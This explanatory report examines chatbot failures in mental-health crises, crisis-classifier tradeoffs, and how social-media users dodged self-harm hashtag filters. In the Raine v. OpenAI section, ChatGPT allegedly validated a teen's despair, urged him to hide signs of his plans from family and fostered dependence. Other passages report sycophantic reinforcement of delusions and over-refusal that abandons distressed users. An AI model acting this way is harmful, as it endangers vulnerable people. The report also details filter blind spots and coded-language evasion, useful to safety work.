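# External guardrails and model retraining as fixes for chatbot failures in mental health crises

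## How chatbots fail people in crisis and where a fix can act

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a conversation. People use them for homework and coding, and to talk about loneliness, fear and thoughts of suicide. Some of the answers have been harmful. Families in the United States have sued OpenAI over deaths and psychotic episodes that they blame on ChatGPT's replies. A crisis failure is a chatbot response that worsens, or fails to address, a user's suicidal, self-harming, delusional or dependent state.

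Developers can respond in two broad ways. They can put safeguards around the model, such as software that detects a dangerous message, blocks a reply, shows a crisis line number or interrupts a very long session. Or they can retrain the model to answer differently. OpenAI does both. Critics argue that added safeguards leave the cause of the harm in place, while developers argue for defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Judging these arguments requires some knowledge of what happens between a user's message and the reply on the screen.

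### The path of a message

A message starts in the interface, the app or web page where the user types. The interface holds account settings, such as the user's stated age, parental controls, and reminders to take a break. Some products also have a memory feature, which saves details from earlier chats and feeds them into later ones.

An input classifier, a model usually much smaller than the chatbot, may then score how likely the message is to belong to a category such as suicidal intent. Engineers have to choose a threshold and decide what happens when a score exceeds it, which could be a block, a banner, an alert to a parent or just a log entry.

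Some products have a router, a component that decides which model answers each message. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

The chosen model receives the message, the conversation so far and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. The model then generates a reply. An output classifier may score that reply and block it, and separate software may add a banner with a crisis line's number. Finally, there may be human review, in which staff read the conversation and decide whether to act.

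OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists several of these parts in ChatGPT as of that August: a model trained to steer suicidal users toward help, classifiers that blocked replies that went against that training, and break reminders in very long sessions. The human reviewers it describes handled users who seemed to be planning to harm someone else. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

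Retraining a chatbot's model changes only its weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces. Developers usually do this in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when they use examples and rewards to shape how it behaves. Thresholds, routing rules, banners, time limits and review queues stay the same. Engineers can also retrain a classifier, but that changes what the product detects, not how the chatbot answers. If a product uses several models, retraining one does not help users whose messages go to another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company had both retrained ChatGPT's default model and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

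### Disposition and external guardrail

A disposition is a model's stable tendency, learned in training, to respond in a certain way across conversations. An external guardrail is a safeguard that operates outside the model without changing its weights, such as a classifier, a router, a banner or a time limit.

A hotline referral can come from the model itself or from software around it, and the user may hardly notice the difference. Suppose a user in the United States writes that they want to die, and the number 988, the national suicide and crisis line, appears on the screen. The model may have written the number because it was trained to. Or a classifier may have flagged the message, and other software may have displayed a card with the number while the model wrote something else.

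One can test whether a referral is a disposition or a guardrail by sending the same message to the model without the surrounding software. It is a disposition if it still appears across many wordings and conversations, and a guardrail if it disappears. By this test, ChatGPT's referral in August 2025 was a disposition, since OpenAI described the logic as "built into model behavior".

External guardrails and retraining fail in different ways. A banner shows the same approved text every time its trigger fires, and it can appear directly above a harmful answer because it is not connected to what the model wrote. A referral that the model has been trained to give can fit the conversation and ask whether the person is safe or whom they could call. But it depends on the model behaving consistently throughout a conversation, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long ones.

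System prompts are a borderline case of external guardrails. A developer can add a line telling the model to give the hotline number, and this counts as an external guardrail because the weights do not change. But the line works only because training has already made the model tend to follow such instructions, so how well it works depends partly on how strong that tendency is.

### Five kinds of failure

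The most obvious failure is supplying dangerous information, as when a user asks about means of self-harm and the model answers. The harm is in an identifiable passage of text, so an output classifier has something specific to detect and trainers have a fairly well-defined target. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions.

Validation of despair or delusion is harder to trace to a single sentence. The model agrees, in a warm and attentive tone, that life is pointless or that strangers are sending the user signals. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. Much of this probably comes from sycophancy, a trait of the model that leads it to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Users may welcome sycophancy until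 it becomes dangerous.

Chatbots take longer to foster dependence. OpenAI describes the worrying pattern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Individual messages may not look alarming, so a classifier that scores them one at a time has little evidence of the pattern. That October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that sues over harm from technology, announced cases on behalf of two users. It alleges that they developed psychosis over several months of manipulation by ChatGPT.

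A chatbot can also miss indirect signs. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says enthusiastically that they can drive around the clock because going two nights without sleep has convinced them they are invincible. In August 2025 the company conceded that ChatGPT might treat this as play and subtly reinforce it by showing curiosity. Because the message doesn't mention illness or danger, a classifier trained on explicit statements would probably pass it, and a model that does not connect sleeplessness and grandiosity with mania would continue responding as usual.

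The opposite error is abandoning the user through refusal. A person discloses a suicidal thought, perhaps for the first time, and gets a stock sentence declining to discuss it. This is a form of over-refusal, which means declining or deflecting a message that deserved an answer. Stricter safeguards can cause it, because lowering a blocking threshold to catch more people at risk also blocks more people who are grieving, sad or researching a school essay.

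### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed later, contains the fullest version of their allegations.

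According to the family, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image, and it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". The family alleges that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT would refuse requests for copyrighted text or a picture of a public figure.

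If those numbers are right, the system mainly lacked a response to the danger it detected. It produced hundreds of flags, but no part of the product ended a conversation because of them. The effect of such a response would have depended heavily on the threshold, since a rule that acted only on scores above 90% would have responded to 6% of the flagged messages, and one that acted above 50% would have responded to 48%. Neither rule would have caught the last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, which the moderation system allegedly scored at 0% for self-harm. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations, and that doing so would have made the danger plain.

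The replies are a separate issue. ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam technical information about methods. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it allegedly answered that this "makes sense in its own dark way". When he mentioned being close to his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had "seen it all". When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign out of their sight. A guardrail might have blocked these replies, but the model wrote them, and on the family's account they fit a pattern that ran for months, which would make them a product of the model's disposition.

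The Raines trace the pattern to decisions at OpenAI. They allege that in May 2024 the company dropped a rule that its models refuse outright to discuss self-harm, and instead told them to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care. The Raines regard the old refusal as a protection, but it could also abandon a frightened person who wanted to talk, so restoring it would replace one kind of failure with another.

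OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They cited his own statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product. They added that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The filing, as quoted by Futurism, also attributes the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT.

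The two sides' counts do not contradict each other. According to Fortune (2025), the family's original complaint said that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, which is consistent with more than 100 referrals. Dividing 100 by 377 would not give a success rate, because the flagged messages may include ChatGPT's own, and some referrals may have followed messages that no system flagged. A referral also does not cancel the replies around it. If both filings are accurate, ChatGPT advised Adam both to seek help and to hide his plans within the same few months.

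In February 2026, California judge Murphy (2026) issued *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, which grouped Raine with other suits against OpenAI. By December 1, the San Francisco proceeding held 33 cases, and the parties were disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to strict liability, or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The litigation could last for years, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. State governments have also sued OpenAI over its safety claims. Florida sued in June and eight more states in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. California sued in November, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*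 (2026).

### Why rarity makes the problem hard

Lawsuits select for the worst outcomes and give no idea of how often users are in danger. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT's traffic, which it called its current best and warned might change materially:

| What the conversation or message indicates | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide: for users, explicit signs of potential planning or intent; for messages, explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
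| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. The estimates imply that, of every million people who use ChatGPT in a week, about 1,500 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are large numbers of people but very small shares of the traffic, which makes accurate detection difficult for any classifier.

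A classifier's recall is the share of real cases it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real cases. If 500 of a million messages (0.05%) contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 999,500 will catch 450 real cases and raise 9,995 false alarms. Its precision is 450 out of 10,445, or about 4%. For psychosis and mania, with 100 real cases in a million messages, the same classifier would have a precision below 1%.

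Engineers can raise the threshold. Suppose that cuts false alarms tenfold and lowers recall to 60%. About 1,300 alarms remain, 300 of them real, so precision rises to 23%, but the classifier now misses 200 crisis messages instead of 50. OpenAI compares this tradeoff to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A false alarm does much more harm if it blocks a conversation or triggers a call to a parent than if it shows a banner the user can ignore. At 4% precision, nearly all of that harm falls on people who were in no danger.

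Measurement is difficult for similar reasons. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain, on average, one with signs of psychosis or mania. To estimate that share with a relative standard error of about 10%, researchers need roughly 100 real cases, so they must go through about a million messages. Software has to do most of that reading, and its mistakes can greatly distort the result. A classifier that mislabels one ordinary message in 2,000 would add about 500 false cases per million, which would double a true rate of 0.05%. OpenAI itself says that small differences in method can change the reported numbers significantly.

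The same difficulty affects any measure of how well a chatbot responds in a crisis. Classifiers most easily find people who state their intent outright, so the measure can miss users who only hint at it, along with the replies they received. The replies are also hard to judge. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI therefore also tests its models before release on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce a bad answer. These conversations provide enough hard cases to compare models, but OpenAI notes that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

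## Classifiers that detect and block crisis content

In the Raine case, OpenAI's moderation system allegedly flagged hundreds of messages but never stopped a conversation. A classifier only produces a score, and whether that score protects anyone depends on what text the classifier receives, where the developer sets the threshold, and what the product does when a score exceeds it.

### From text to action

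A classifier needs the least compute when it reads only the newest message, but it then misses important context. "I've made up my mind" means something different after a conversation about suicide than after one about changing jobs. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the health company Sword Health that reads each user message together with the whole conversation before it.

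MindGuard is a small language model that Sword Health trained to label messages as safe, a self-harm risk, or a risk of harm to others. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" when it writes the label. The score measures how closely a message resembles training examples labeled unsafe, not the chance that the person will attempt suicide. Nobody, including clinicians, can predict an attempt with certainty, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

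The score therefore depends heavily on what the developer counts as unsafe. Under Sword Health's definitions, safe content includes depression without suicidal thoughts, accounts of past trauma, and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work". A classifier that detects only sensitive topics would flag many of these.

After the classifier runs, the system applies a threshold and then takes an action, which varies a great deal between companies. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, uses three levels: continue the conversation, show resources and continue, or replace the conversation with a fixed block. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the large developers' published policies as of February 2026. Anthropic's classifier triggers a crisis banner in its chatbot, Claude. Google's policy for Gemini is to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Meta supplies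 a classifier called Llama Guard and lets product developers choose the action.

When OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm by a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, a small trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert unless they have opted out. The company accepts that some of these alarms will be false and considers that better than not alerting parents.

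### Reading the user and reading the reply

MindGuard classifies only the user's messages. An input classifier like this can act before the chatbot responds, but it cannot assess whether the response would have been good or bad.

An output classifier checks a chatbot's replies. In July 2026, the Quebec research institute Mila and the nonprofit ROOST released one that checks for encouragement of suicide and instructions for it. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor, and developers can adjust how many misses and false alarms they will tolerate. Mila (2026) notes that it checks each reply separately, without using the conversation that led to it.

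Many products use both kinds of classifier, which catch different failures. If a user calmly describes a plan to stop sleeping and the chatbot encourages them, the message may pass an input classifier, and an output classifier is more likely to catch the problem. If a user says they want to die and the chatbot changes the subject, the reply may look harmless on its own, and only the user's message reveals the problem.

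### Recall, precision and specificity

Medical papers usually refer to recall as sensitivity and report it with specificity, the share of harmless messages that a classifier correctly lets through. A specificity of 99% means the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages.

In the earlier example, 500 of a million messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the classifier had 90% recall and 99% specificity. At 95% recall, the classifier would catch 475 of those messages instead of 450. But it would still raise 9,995 false alarms, so precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.5%.

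Specificity matters far more. At 99.9% specificity, false alarms fall to about 1,000 and precision rises to 32%. Accuracy, the share of all messages labeled correctly, is nearly useless as a guide because a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99.95% accurate.

Output classifiers would probably raise an even higher share of false alarms. Suppose one in ten of those 500 messages receives a harmful reply. The classifier then has to find 50 harmful replies in a million, and with the same recall and specificity, fewer than 1 in 200 of its alarms would be correct. If each alarm blocks a reply, nearly all the blocked replies would be harmless.

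False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a classifier has a 1% false alarm rate per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person's writing style stays much the same, and a classifier that misclassifies one of their messages is likely to misclassify others. The false alarms would then fall on fewer people, with more for each of them.

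### Moving the threshold

Farinhas and colleagues measured how many extra false alarms a lower threshold causes, using 1,134 user messages from conversations in which psychologists played patients. They compared MindGuard with general-purpose classifiers from Meta (Llama Guard) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard). The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Classifier | False alarm rate at 90% recall | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
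| --- | --- | --- |
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% |

In a million messages containing 500 real cases, raising MindGuard's recall from 90% to 95% would catch 25 more of those cases but add about 23,000 false alarms, or some 920 for each additional catch. These numbers are rough because only 3.7% of the test messages, about 42, were unsafe, so the difference between 90% and 95% recall is just two messages. Every test conversation was also about mental health, where harmless messages are easy to mistake for dangerous ones. Messages on other topics, such as requests for recipes or code, would cause fewer false alarms.

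A developer can reduce this tradeoff by adding a second check. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a newer Sword Health system in which a fast classifier passes everything it flags to a slower reasoning model, which tries to separate current danger from metaphor, exaggeration and reflection on the past. In their test on a public set of human-written messages, the second check cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1.6%, while recall fell from 88.8% to 87.7%. The mental health chatbot Ash uses a similar two-step process to trigger its crisis banner, according to *Beyond Simulations*.

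In a million messages with 500 real cases, that second check would remove about 84,000 false alarms and five or six real cases. This is a very good tradeoff, and the slow model only has to process the messages the fast one flags. But roughly 16,000 false alarms would remain, so precision would still be under 3%.

### How well purpose-built filters detect crises

Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company, built a filter specifically for mental health crises and funded a study of it, *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025). Eight of the study's nine authors worked for Verily and held equity in it. The filter is a large language model given detailed instructions. It first checks whether a message indicates a crisis and then assigns a type, such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse or substance misuse. Nelson, Wong and colleagues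 tested it on single user messages in October 2025.

The team used language models to write 1,800 test messages, half describing crises and half about other health matters, such as appointments, insurance and lab results. Two clinicians on the team labeled all of them. The researchers also took 794 human-written messages from a dataset published by NVIDIA, all categorized as suicide and self-harm, and again had two clinicians check the labels. They ran two general moderation tools, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, on both sets.

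| Filter | Recall, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Recall, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

Verily's filter performed almost perfectly on Verily's own messages in large part because they were easy to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and the other messages included questions about insurance bills, which are hard to mistake for a crisis. The set included few messages from people who are harder to classify, such as the bereaved or patients describing a suicide attempt from years ago. The filter's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% on Verily's messages to 14.1% on NVIDIA's.

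OpenAI's tool missed 523 of Verily's 900 crisis messages, but many of those belonged to categories it was not designed to detect. Its recall was 10% for neglect and 21% for psychosis, against 68% for suicide and 92% for violence toward others. It raised just one false alarm in 900 harmless messages, which suggests a very strict threshold. A looser one would presumably have caught more crisis messages. The study tested each tool at only one setting, so the comparison cannot fully separate better detection from a lower threshold for raising alarms.

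The comparison on NVIDIA's messages is fairer because all three tools cover suicide and self-harm. Verily's filter still had a detection rate about ten percentage points higher than OpenAI's, and the three false alarm rates did not differ significantly. A specialized filter therefore probably detects more, though by much less than the first comparison implies.

Nelson and colleagues also projected their filter's precision when crises are rare. If 0.5% of messages were crises, the lowest rate they considered, precision would be 38% based on Verily's messages and 3% based on NVIDIA's. At the 0.05% that OpenAI estimates for suicidal thoughts, the same arithmetic gives about 6% and 0.3%. They concluded that even the best filters raise too many false alarms to work without human review. Even at 6% precision, reviewers would have to read about 8,500 alarms for every million messages.

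Later tests have used longer conversations. Areias and colleagues tested Sword Health's two-step system on conversations in which language models simulated patients. Five psychologists marked each point where they saw a risk that called for action. The system caught 92% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, but it caught only 57% of the individual messages the psychologists had marked.

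Part of that gap comes from disagreement about when danger begins. The psychologists themselves chose the same message as the starting point in only 61% of the dangerous conversations that more than one of them had flagged. But the system was more often late than early. It first raised an alarm one turn after the psychologists did in 14% of dangerous conversations, and at least two turns after in another 21%. Such a delay may matter little for a suggestion to call a crisis line, but it matters much more if the chatbot has already answered a request for dangerous information.

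The output classifier from Mila and ROOST also performs worse on harder tests. ROOST reports near-perfect precision and recall on 1,200 synthetic examples, but recall of about 89% on a smaller, handwritten set with indirect and coded language. Coded language has long been a problem for social media filters, and users adapt in ways that a fixed test set cannot capture. Like Verily and Sword Health, Mila and ROOST tested their own product, and none of these tests used a random sample of real chatbot traffic.

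### OpenAI's missed blocks

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked. The company said this usually happened because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it’s seeing", and that it was adjusting thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should.

The classifier may have recognized that a passage concerned self-harm but underestimated its severity, scoring it below the level at which ChatGPT blocks content. OpenAI did not explain why the scores were low. One likely reason is that a passage can seem mild by itself but serious in light of what the user said an hour earlier.

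Lowering the threshold catches content that scored just under it, but not content that the classifier badly misjudged. If the Raine family is right that the moderation system scored Adam's last image at 0% for self-harm, any threshold low enough to catch that image would have flagged nearly everything. Catching such images would take a better classifier, or one that uses more of the conversation. OpenAI published no figures on how often its blocks had failed or how many harmless replies the new thresholds would stop.

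### What an output filter cannot do

Output filters are reasonably good at finding forbidden passages. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested a range of them on harmful exchanges, with 100 in each category. In the category labeled SH, which most likely stands for self-harm, OpenAI's moderation tool detected 87%, the newer Llama Guard 4 detected 64%, and the best filters detected more than 90%.

The same OpenAI tool did far worse at detecting harmful counseling. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three general moderation tools on 258 transcripts of human counseling sessions, 104 of them low quality, and compared the results with their own labels of harmful or inappropriate counselor replies. OpenAI's tool flagged 9% of those replies, Google's ShieldGemma 3% and Meta's Llama Guard 34%.

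Even Llama Guard's 34% is misleading, because its overall scores imply that it also flagged about a third of the acceptable replies, hardly better than chance. Around 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers much of what counselors ordinarily do. Kim and colleagues then trained a small model specifically to recognize harmful counseling. It caught 51%, but its scores imply that it also flagged roughly 35% of acceptable replies. Chatbots write differently from human counselors, so these rates may not carry over exactly, but the general tools would probably fail on chatbot replies for the same reason. They look for categories such as violence, harassment and self-harm, and a reply can be dismissive or give terrible advice without containing any of them.

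Warm agreement is the clearest example of harmful content that a classifier could miss. ChatGPT's alleged replies to Adam Raine about the meaninglessness of life and about his brother contain no instructions and no explicit encouragement to die. A filter for forbidden content would find nothing obvious to block in them, and one strict enough to block them would also block a lot of ordinary sympathy.

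Developers can write rules about what a good reply must contain, but these have drawbacks too. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) worked with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology on four such rules. One requires a crisis resource whenever the user's message signals a crisis. Another forbids affirming self-harm but always allows the chatbot to validate the emotion behind it. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the message and the reply, a text search looks for the numbers 988 and 911, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict.

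The text search was useful because a language model asked to apply the rules directly wrongly flagged 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource when they already contained one. But the rule-based check raised more false crisis alarms than that model did, 48% against 28%. It defaulted to the most cautious answer whenever it could not establish a fact. A revision of the system raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16% on 500 health prompts that looked sensitive but that most of a panel of guard models had classified as harmless. The two trainees saw these drawbacks and chose to keep the cautious setting.

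Blocking also leaves the user without an answer. Lyu and colleagues' system replaces the blocked reply with a stock message, whose wording they did not evaluate. ROOST lists proposing a safer reply as future work for the Mila classifier. Farinhas and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can refuse to write malicious software without doing harm, but that withdrawing from a distressed person can deepen shame and discourage them from disclosing more. Saltz and Leibowicz likewise argue that ending a conversation with a crisis number is not necessarily adequate support. A product could instead discard the bad reply and have the chatbot write another, but the new reply would come from the same model, with the same tendencies that produced the first.

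## How users evaded self-harm and eating-disorder filters on social media

Social media companies were filtering posts about eating disorders and self-harm a decade before ChatGPT existed, and researchers have documented how users got around the filters. Many of the filters acted on hashtags, the words or phrases after a # sign that link posts on the same subject.

### Instagram's 2012 restrictions

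In February 2012, a Huffington Post article described Tumblr blogs that promoted extreme thinness, and other outlets soon criticized Instagram and Pinterest too. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) recounts that by May all three platforms had announced restrictions on pro-eating-disorder content, which presents an eating disorder as a lifestyle instead of an illness. Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags and showed a notice before the results for others. Hashtags were convenient to moderate because users had already labeled their own posts, while image-recognition software was still unreliable.

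Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. For each of 17 hashtags that Instagram had restricted, they searched for spellings with letters added, dropped or swapped. They found hundreds of variants, an average of about 40 per hashtag, and the alterations became more complex over time.

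Posts with the altered tags drew 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. They also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider eating-disorder community did, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's summary of the study.

The summary's full headline includes the claim that banning words "makes it worse", which the data don't establish. Chancellor and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by Instagram's restrictions, and people who are more seriously ill may be more willing to learn a new spelling. In that case, the restrictions separated these users from the rest without making anyone sicker. The study also could not count the people who searched for a restricted tag, found nothing and gave up.

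Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed it up in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*. They used more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more common and less like the original words. Newcomers drove the change. Those who adopted the most altered spellings tended to stay active longer, and posts with such spellings received more likes. Communities often use distinctive spelling to build solidarity and set themselves apart, so spellings that began as a way around the filter had probably also become a sign of membership.

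The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting links to help organizations on the search results page. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would have less reason to evade these measures because they could still search for the tags.

### Ordinary words as codes

Self-harm tags went through the same process. Megan Moreno, a physician and researcher in Seattle, told the radio station KNKX that Instagram blocked an obvious tag, users added a letter to the end, Instagram eventually blocked the longer version, and users added another letter.

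In *Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) examined the other tags on 201 public posts that used one of these longer spellings. They identified ten ambiguous tags for self-harm, some of them everyday words that an outsider would not connect with injury. Another tag, for a broader community around self-harm and mental illness, had about 900,000 search results at the first count and more than 1.5 million at the second. Those counts include every post under the tag, some of which may not have been harmful. Only a third of the relevant tags triggered Instagram's content warning.

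Blocking a misspelled word hides almost no unrelated posts, but blocking an everyday word also hides many innocent ones. Liba Rubenstein, a policy director at Tumblr, pointed out in BuzzFeed News' *Inside The Secret World Of Teen Suicide Hashtags* that one such everyday tag could mean many other things. She also argued that "removing the content doesn't remove the issue".

### Communities that mostly stopped using tags

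Researchers who search by hashtag miss untagged posts, just as the filters do. Gerrard therefore looked for pro-eating-disorder posts in other ways. Instagram restricted searches for hashtags but not for people, so Gerrard searched account names and profiles for the restricted terms and found 96 accounts, 74 of them public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed topics related to eating disorders and collected 50 blogs that the site recommended.

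Only 779 (30%) of the 2,612 posts Gerrard analyzed had any hashtag, with 35% on Instagram and 22% on Tumblr. Users recognized one another by details in their profiles and by the style of their images. Some profiles denied supporting eating disorders, which Gerrard interprets partly as a message to moderators. Some users also announced a backup account in case the platform closed their main one. Gerrard needed a long time to learn these signals, but a paid moderator has a few seconds to judge a post.

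The 30% figure is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, because Gerrard did not measure how often other users leave their posts untagged. Gerrard found stronger evidence that the platforms' own software kept promoting this content even though they had blocked one way of finding it. Gerrard posted nothing and followed no other users, but Instagram began recommending similar content after Gerrard saved some posts, and Pinterest sent emails promoting such images almost daily.

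### Recent platform filters

Users continued to evade filters in the 2020s. In June 2025, TikTok banned a hashtag associated with extreme thinness after a warning from European regulators, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025). An opinion piece in Marie Claire noted that users quickly switched to an altered spelling. Seven months after the ban, *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* (Little, 2026) reported that TikTok had still recommended pro-eating-disorder videos to an account run by the watchdog group Media Matters.

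Misspelling was the first trick that users tried after 2012, and Meta was still working on it in 2026. Instagram already blocks searches for certain terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In October 2025, Meta announced in *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) that it would block a wider range of mature terms for teenagers, such as "alcohol", and that it was "working to make sure" the block would cover misspellings. It repeated those words six months later in *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026). Meta did not say how well Instagram handles misspellings of the older self-harm terms.

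Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025), in *Digital mental health and hidden support*, analyzed 400 TikTok posts about self-harm from early 2024. They found about a quarter through hashtags and the rest through a simulated account that liked and saved such posts for 90 days. None of the posts carried a warning from TikTok, and 97.5% of the accounts were still active. Users described injuries in metaphors, replaced real images with cartoons or game clips, and in some captions asked viewers to block rather than report them.

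The study shows that a new account could find several hundred such posts within three months, mostly through TikTok's recommendations. Its figures do not measure how often evasion succeeds, because the researchers excluded deleted posts and suspended accounts, so the sample left out anything TikTok had already caught.

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a Chinese study of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the apps Douyin and Kwai, found coded terms in the text of at least 11% of them. The terms covered several kinds of dangerous or illegal behavior as well as self-destructive acts. They were stable, so a platform could learn them. Pro-eating-disorder codes seem harder to keep up with. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), they change quickly, and users also communicate through images and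 sounds, which a text filter cannot read.

### Why the cycle repeats

A filter rule has to specify something software can check with little computation, and for years that was a string of letters. A user can change the string in seconds. The platform then has to notice the new version, work out what it means and decide whether to block it, and by then other users may have learned it.

Each round of blocking also makes posts harder to filter, as users move from misspellings to everyday words. If they then stop using hashtags, a hashtag filter can't detect their posts.

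Banning a hashtag does not change people's reasons for posting. *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, a study of people who had posted pictures of their injuries on Instagram, is named after one of those reasons and concludes that blocking hashtags alone "is not a solution". Slang in self-harm communities strengthens group identity as well as hiding what members are talking about, according to *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*. In the TikTok sample, 10.9% of posts stated that self-harm made the user feel better, and only 1.3% mentioned seeking support.

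When users moved to new hashtags, the platform also lost track of the group. Instagram displayed its notices about help on restricted hashtags, so by switching tags they avoided the block but also stopped seeing the notices. Parents, clinicians and researchers who knew only the old tags would have found fewer posts there and could have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The filters might still prevent some harm by keeping posts that show self-injury away from newcomers, since many participants in the Instagram interviews had followed accounts with such posts before they posted any pictures of their own. Gerrard thinks hashtag bans seem designed for people who are curious but not yet part of a community. None of these studies measured how many people the bans kept out, but Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers adopted the most altered spellings, which indicates that plenty of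 people still got in.

### How far the precedent applies to chatbots

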